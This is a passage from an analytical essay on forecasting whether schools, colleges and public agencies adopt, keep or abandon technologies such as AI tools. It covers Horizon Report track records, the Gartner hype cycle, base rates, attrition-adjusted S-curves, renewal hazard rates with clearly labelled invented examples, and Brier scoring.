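The Horizon Reports are better evidence than a single famous forecast because they form a series. Each year a panel of experts picked several technologies and estimated how soon colleges or schools would widely adopt them. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, took over the college edition after the original publisher closed in 2017.

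The panels kept pushing back several of their forecasts, as Edison had. Downes points out that four successive reports placed games two to three years away, and the next one dropped them without explanation. Young (2019), in *New ‘Horizon Report’ Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong*, reports that the 2016 panel expected augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world, to matter by about 2019. The 2019 panel said it was still four to five years away.

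Researchers have scored the NMC Horizon reports by counting academic articles about each technology. Martin and colleagues did this first, in 2011 (Grussendorf, 2018, *A critical assessment of the NMC Horizon reports project*). Others applied the method to the school editions of 2011 to 2017 and classed 41% of the predictions as accurate or late. By this measure the panels had been too cautious about games, because articles on games in education more than tripled between 2011 and 2018. But EDUCAUSE's own review treated gaming as something that hadn't caught on. One reason was that most games suited only a single course, so lecturers had to find and test a new one for each class. Article counts measure researchers' interest in a technology, which can be high even when few teachers use it.

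EDUCAUSE (2019) predicted that colleges would adopt AI in two to three years, and blockchain and virtual assistants in four to five. Blockchain, a shared digital ledger that colleges hoped to use for transcripts, has not come into common use there. The forecasts for AI and virtual assistants are harder to judge. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and spread quickly, so a generous judge could count both as correct. But the panel's examples of virtual assistants were voice products such as Siri and Alexa, and its examples of AI included reminding students about unsubmitted assignments that were nearly due. A strict judge would count both forecasts as wrong because ChatGPT is not the kind of technology the panel described.

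The reports may also have influenced the purchases they predicted. Grussendorf surveyed learning technologists, mostly in Britain, and 30 of the 64 who answered most of the questions said the reports influenced their decisions about which technologies to adopt. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be lower. Still, a well-known forecast can help sell a product without getting people to use it. Corporate members of the original publisher, including Apple and Pearson, had access to the panels.

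The most common error in these forecasts is to treat one kind of evidence as another. Edison inferred adoption from what film could do, and Arnett inferred the adoption of online courses from the use of digital tools. Officials often assume that institutions will use what they buy. In May 2014, Themistocles Sparangis, the chief technology director of the Los Angeles schools, told Hill, "We're on the cusp now of that big revolution." The district had bought iPads, but the superintendent cancelled the contract three months later.

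Assuming that every new technology will disappoint also makes forecasts less accurate, because sceptics sometimes underestimate adoption. Cuban expected school computers to remain limited to a keen minority. A South Korean publisher predicted that at most about 3% of schools would keep AI textbooks after they lost their legal status, but 19% did.

### Tests of the hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner markets its hype cycle as "an objective map" that can keep organisations from adopting a technology too early or giving up on it too soon. In the standard drawing, every technology that falls into the "trough of disillusionment" eventually recovers. An official who relied on this drawing would keep paying for a disappointing product and wait for it to improve.

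Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle. The Economist traced technologies through Gartner's data in 2024 and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Many others spread without these swings. Of those that fell into the trough of disappointment, an estimated six in ten never recovered. If the two estimates describe the same technologies, about half of all the technologies fell into the trough, and three in ten stayed there. Forecasters can use the roughly 40% chance of recovery as a base rate, but it is a weak reason to wait for a technology to recover.

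Earlier tests of the hype cycle were also unfavourable. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's databases and found "incongruences". Icon Ventures, the investor Michael Mullany's firm, reviewed 20 years of hype cycles and concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020) summarises two of Mullany's findings, that many technologies die and that observers missed major ones even as they became mainstream. The second finding is a serious problem for forecasters, because a list of hyped technologies leaves out those that spread quietly, as the overhead projector did in schools.

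Gartner's analysts also place each technology on the curve by judgement, and the vertical axis, "expectations", has no unit, so an outsider can't easily show that a placement is wrong. Gartner (2024) announced in August 2024 that generative AI had passed its peak. Over the next two years, more pupils and teachers used AI for schoolwork while New York and Los Angeles restricted it. A single curve can't represent both trends, so it doesn't help much to predict whether a particular agency will renew a contract.

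### Reference classes and base rates

A better way to start is to find a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and work out its base rate. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for whatever is unusual about the new case. The choice of class can matter more than any later adjustment.

| Reference class | Record | Share still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Learning management systems at American colleges | About 2.5% replaced each year | 86% after six years |
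| Digital products and services among British consumers | 168 of 350 adopters stopped between 2019 and late 2020 | 52% after about a year |
| AI textbooks in South Korean schools | Adoption fell from 37% to 19% of schools | 51% after one semester |

None of these figures exactly fits an AI tool in a public office. Colleges run every course through a learning management system, consumers can stop using an app without asking anyone, and the South Korean law changed during the summer. The South Korean figure also rests on the assumption that the schools in the second semester were among those in the first.

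The best reference class depends on what people use the AI for. An assistant built into an agency's office software resembles the college systems, because dropping it may mean dropping the rest of the software. A tutoring app that a school bought with a grant is closer to the classroom machines of earlier decades. Software that scores benefit claimants fits best with other government algorithms, but the best list of those covers only cancelled or paused systems, so it can't supply a base rate. Where two classes seem equally suitable, the forecaster should make a forecast from each and report the range.

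### S-curves and the agencies that leave

Many forecasts of adoption use an S-curve, in which a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new adopters. The usual formula for the share of adopters in year t is

share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the speed of growth and m is the year in which the share reaches half of L.

The ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. Christensen's figures put the online share at about 0.045% in 2000 and 1% in 2007. A curve through those two points reaches 67% in 2019 if the ceiling is 100%, but only 9.6% if the ceiling is 10%. Christensen's forecast of 50% assumed somewhat slower growth than the first curve but still required a high ceiling. The early growth could not show whether online courses would spread to most pupils or only to those who, say, needed a subject their school didn't teach.

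The standard S-curve also doesn't account for adopters who leave. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009) observe that researchers had rarely modelled how services spread or measured how departures affect growth. They distinguish customers who give up a category from those who switch to another supplier. Their paper *The Effects of Attrition on the Growth and Equity of Competitive Services* shows that ignoring departures biases estimates of how a service spreads.

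Suppose 20 agencies sign up for a tool each year, and a quarter of its users leave each year. After the fifth round of signings, the supplier can truthfully announce that 100 agencies have adopted the tool, but only 61 still have it. If this continues, the number of users will level off at 80, when 20 agencies join and 20 leave each year. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the number of users would think the market was full, even though agencies were still joining and leaving.

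### Hazard rates and a worked example

Forecasters can model abandonment directly with a hazard rate, the share of surviving adoptions that end in each period. Subtracting each period's hazard rate from one and multiplying the results gives the share of adoptions that survive all the periods. In public institutions, most of the risk of abandonment comes at contract renewal, because an agency in the middle of a contract has usually already committed the money.

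A renewal rate counts only contracts that have reached their renewal date. Suppose 50 agencies have signed, 30 have reached their renewal date, and 18 of those renewed. The renewal rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. A supplier could instead report that it has kept 38 of its 50 customers, or 76%, but that figure includes 20 agencies that have not yet had a chance to leave.

The following example is invented. One hundred agencies sign three-year contracts for an AI tool. Forty build it into their core work, and each of these renews with probability 0.9. The other 60 do not, and each renews with probability 0.5. The expected numbers are:

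| | Committed agencies | Other agencies | Total | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 40 | 60 | 100 | |
| After one renewal | 36 | 30 | 66 | 66% |
| After two renewals | 32.4 | 15 | about 47 | 72% |

The renewal rate rises from 66% to 72% because the less committed agencies leave first, which raises the committed agencies' share of the group from 40% at the first decision to 55% at the second. No individual agency has become more likely to renew. By the sixth renewal the rate would be 87%. A forecaster who took that figure from a supplier's oldest customers and applied it to 100 new ones would predict that 76 remain after two renewals, instead of 47.

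A legislature or court might also ban the tool. If the chance of a ban is 5% a year, the chance of no ban in six years is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. That cuts the expected number of agencies still using the tool from 47 to about 35. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Left after two renewals | Left after allowing for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 35 |
| 20 agencies build the tool into core work | 36 | 27 |
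| 60 agencies build the tool into core work | 59 | 43 |
| Committed agencies renew with probability 0.8 | 41 | 30 |
| Committed agencies renew with probability 0.95 | 51 | 38 |
| Other agencies renew with probability 0.3 | 38 | 28 |
| Other agencies renew with probability 0.7 | 62 | 45 |
| Yearly chance of a ban is 2% | 47 | 42 |
| Yearly chance of a ban is 10% | 47 | 25 |

The less committed agencies matter a great deal because there are more of them and they are harder to predict. A forecaster who studies only the supplier's showcase customers will learn little about them. Contract length matters even more if renewal probabilities stay the same. With one-year contracts, the agencies would face six decisions in six years, and only 22 would remain before allowing for a ban. In practice, agencies would probably renew a one-year contract more readily than a three-year one, so a forecaster shouldn't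 apply the renewal rate from one kind of contract to the other.

The forecaster also needs to know who could impose a ban, as well as how likely one is, because the same average of 35 survivors can describe very different situations. If each agency faces its own separate risk of a ban, the number of survivors will probably be close to 35, and the chance that more than 40 remain is about 9%. If all the agencies are in one state and a single law would cover them, there is a 74% chance of no ban, which would leave about 47 survivors, and a 26% chance of a ban that leaves none. The chance that more than 40 remain is then about 70%.

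### Questions to ask before a renewal date

In real cases, a forecaster can look for the committed agencies by checking a few facts some months before the contract ends.

| Question | Where to look | A good sign for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays after the grant? | Next year's approved budget | A regular budget line that covers support and training |
| Do staff use it weekly? | Login records for an ordinary month | Most licensed staff use it in every week |
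| What depends on it? | Examination rules, legal duties, links to records | Some staff could not do their jobs the next morning without it |
| Who would defend it? | Union positions, public comments by users | Organised staff or clients who would lose something |
| Who is organised against it? | Petitions, lawsuits, draft laws, election dates | No group with the votes or legal power to stop it |

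The budget question matters most for projects that began with a grant, because few of those became part of ordinary work. A forecaster measuring weekly use should avoid the month after a training course, when curiosity raises the figures. Staff may also be using AI the agency hasn't approved, which would show demand for AI but not for this contract.

Research on consumers supports some of these questions. *Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* reports a survey of online service users. Those likely to quit and those who stayed differed in how useful they found the service, how well it suited them, how much they used it, and whether they used other products alongside it. Later adopters were more likely to quit because the service disappointed them than because they had found a replacement. If agencies behave similarly, forecasters should assign a lower probability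 of renewal to those that buy AI late because their neighbours have it.

The invented example shows how much one answer should change a forecast. Suppose most staff use the tool weekly in 80% of committed agencies but only 20% of the others. Finding high weekly use then raises the estimated chance that an agency is committed from 40% to 73%, and the chance that it will renew from 66% to 79%. Without high weekly use, the chance of renewal falls only to 56%, which is why agencies can keep renewing a disused tool for years.

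The answers overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't make a full adjustment for each. An agency that depends on a tool has usually budgeted for it, and its staff usually use it every week. A ban is an exception because it can end an adoption even when every other answer is favorable.

### Wording a forecast that can be scored

A useful forecast specifies the institution, the product, the deadline and the record that will determine whether it was right. "AI will become entrenched in local government" can't be scored because it doesn't specify which AI, how many governments or by when. Christensen's forecast had a number and a date, but it didn't specify what qualified as an online course or who would count them.

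Purchase, use and renewal need separate forecasts. For an invented county that is considering an AI drafting tool, they might read:

- **Purchase:** By 30 June 2027, the county will sign a paid contract of at least a year for a generative AI drafting tool. Probability: 60%.
- **Use:** If it signs, at least half of licensed staff will use the tool in each of the four weeks beginning 2 October 2028, according to the supplier's logs. Probability: 44%.
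- **Renewal:** If it signs, the county will pay the same supplier for at least another 12 months within 90 days of the contract's end. Probability: 66%.

The last two probabilities apply only if the county buys the tool. The chance that it buys and renews is 0.6 × 0.66, or about 40%, and the chance that it buys and reaches the weekly use target is about 26%. Someone who heard only that the county would "probably adopt AI" might think both outcomes were much more likely.

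The forecaster should also decide in advance how to count ambiguous cases. A county might replace the paid tool with a free version, as one British department did with Copilot, or the supplier might rename the tool or add it to a larger package. A fourth forecast could cover whether the county still pays any supplier for a tool of this kind.

The *Brier score*, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 66% chance of renewal scores 0.12 if the county renews and 0.44 if it doesn't. In the invented example, giving every agency the base rate of 66% would produce an average score of 0.224. Knowing which agencies had high weekly use would lower the average only to 0.211, and knowing exactly which were committed would lower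 it to 0.186. Even a well-informed forecaster will often be wrong about a single agency, so a fair test needs dozens of agencies.

### How far better AI should change the forecast

Base rates come from older technologies, most of which changed little between purchase and renewal. An AI tool may improve greatly during an agency's three-year contract. Forecasters can anticipate some of this improvement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts with results on several tests of AI ability. The median forecast was right or fairly close on four of them, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters had apparently failed to extend the existing trend.

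The case for a large adjustment is that better AI could remove the reasons agencies give up. Staff who stopped using a tool because it made mistakes may return once mistakes are rare. A better tool can also do more of an office's work, which would move agencies into the committed group. Suppose that 60 agencies become committed instead of 40, and the others renew with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. About 68 agencies would then remain after two renewals. Allowing for a ban reduces that to 50, compared with 35 in the original example.

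The case for a small adjustment is that many decisions to abandon technology have little to do with its quality. Better AI doesn't extend a grant or persuade a hostile legislature. Arnett compares schools with factories that replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. Output hardly changed until three decades later, when managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. He thought online learning might need another two decades to change teaching. According to a recent Gartner summary, organisations' concerns about generative AI have also shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth the money.

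More capable AI might provoke more opposition. If the improvements in the optimistic case also doubled the yearly chance of a ban to 10%, 36 agencies would remain, almost the same number as before.

A forecaster can choose between these cases by asking why agencies left in the past and adjusting only for the departures that a better product would have prevented. In the invented example, 34 agencies leave at the first renewal. If a third of them leave because of errors, and better AI would keep half of that third, about six more agencies would stay and the renewal rate would rise from 66% to 72%. The share of preventable departures will vary. Technical problems figured in most of the dropped projects that AI practitioners described, while ethical objections dominated public controversies over algorithms.

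For renewals in the next year or two, adding five to ten percentage points to the forecast probability seems reasonable for tools that staff use to draft, summarise or plan. The increase should be close to zero where the main threat is a ban or a missing budget. A large adjustment is easier to justify over five years or more, because agencies will have had time to reorganise their work and the product may be able to do jobs that nobody considered when they signed the contract.

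These increases apply to the category, but rapid progress can be a reason to lower the forecast for a particular supplier, because a rival's new model may overtake its product before the contract ends. The British government closed several of its own AI tools partly because commercial products had overtaken them, but its departments kept using AI.
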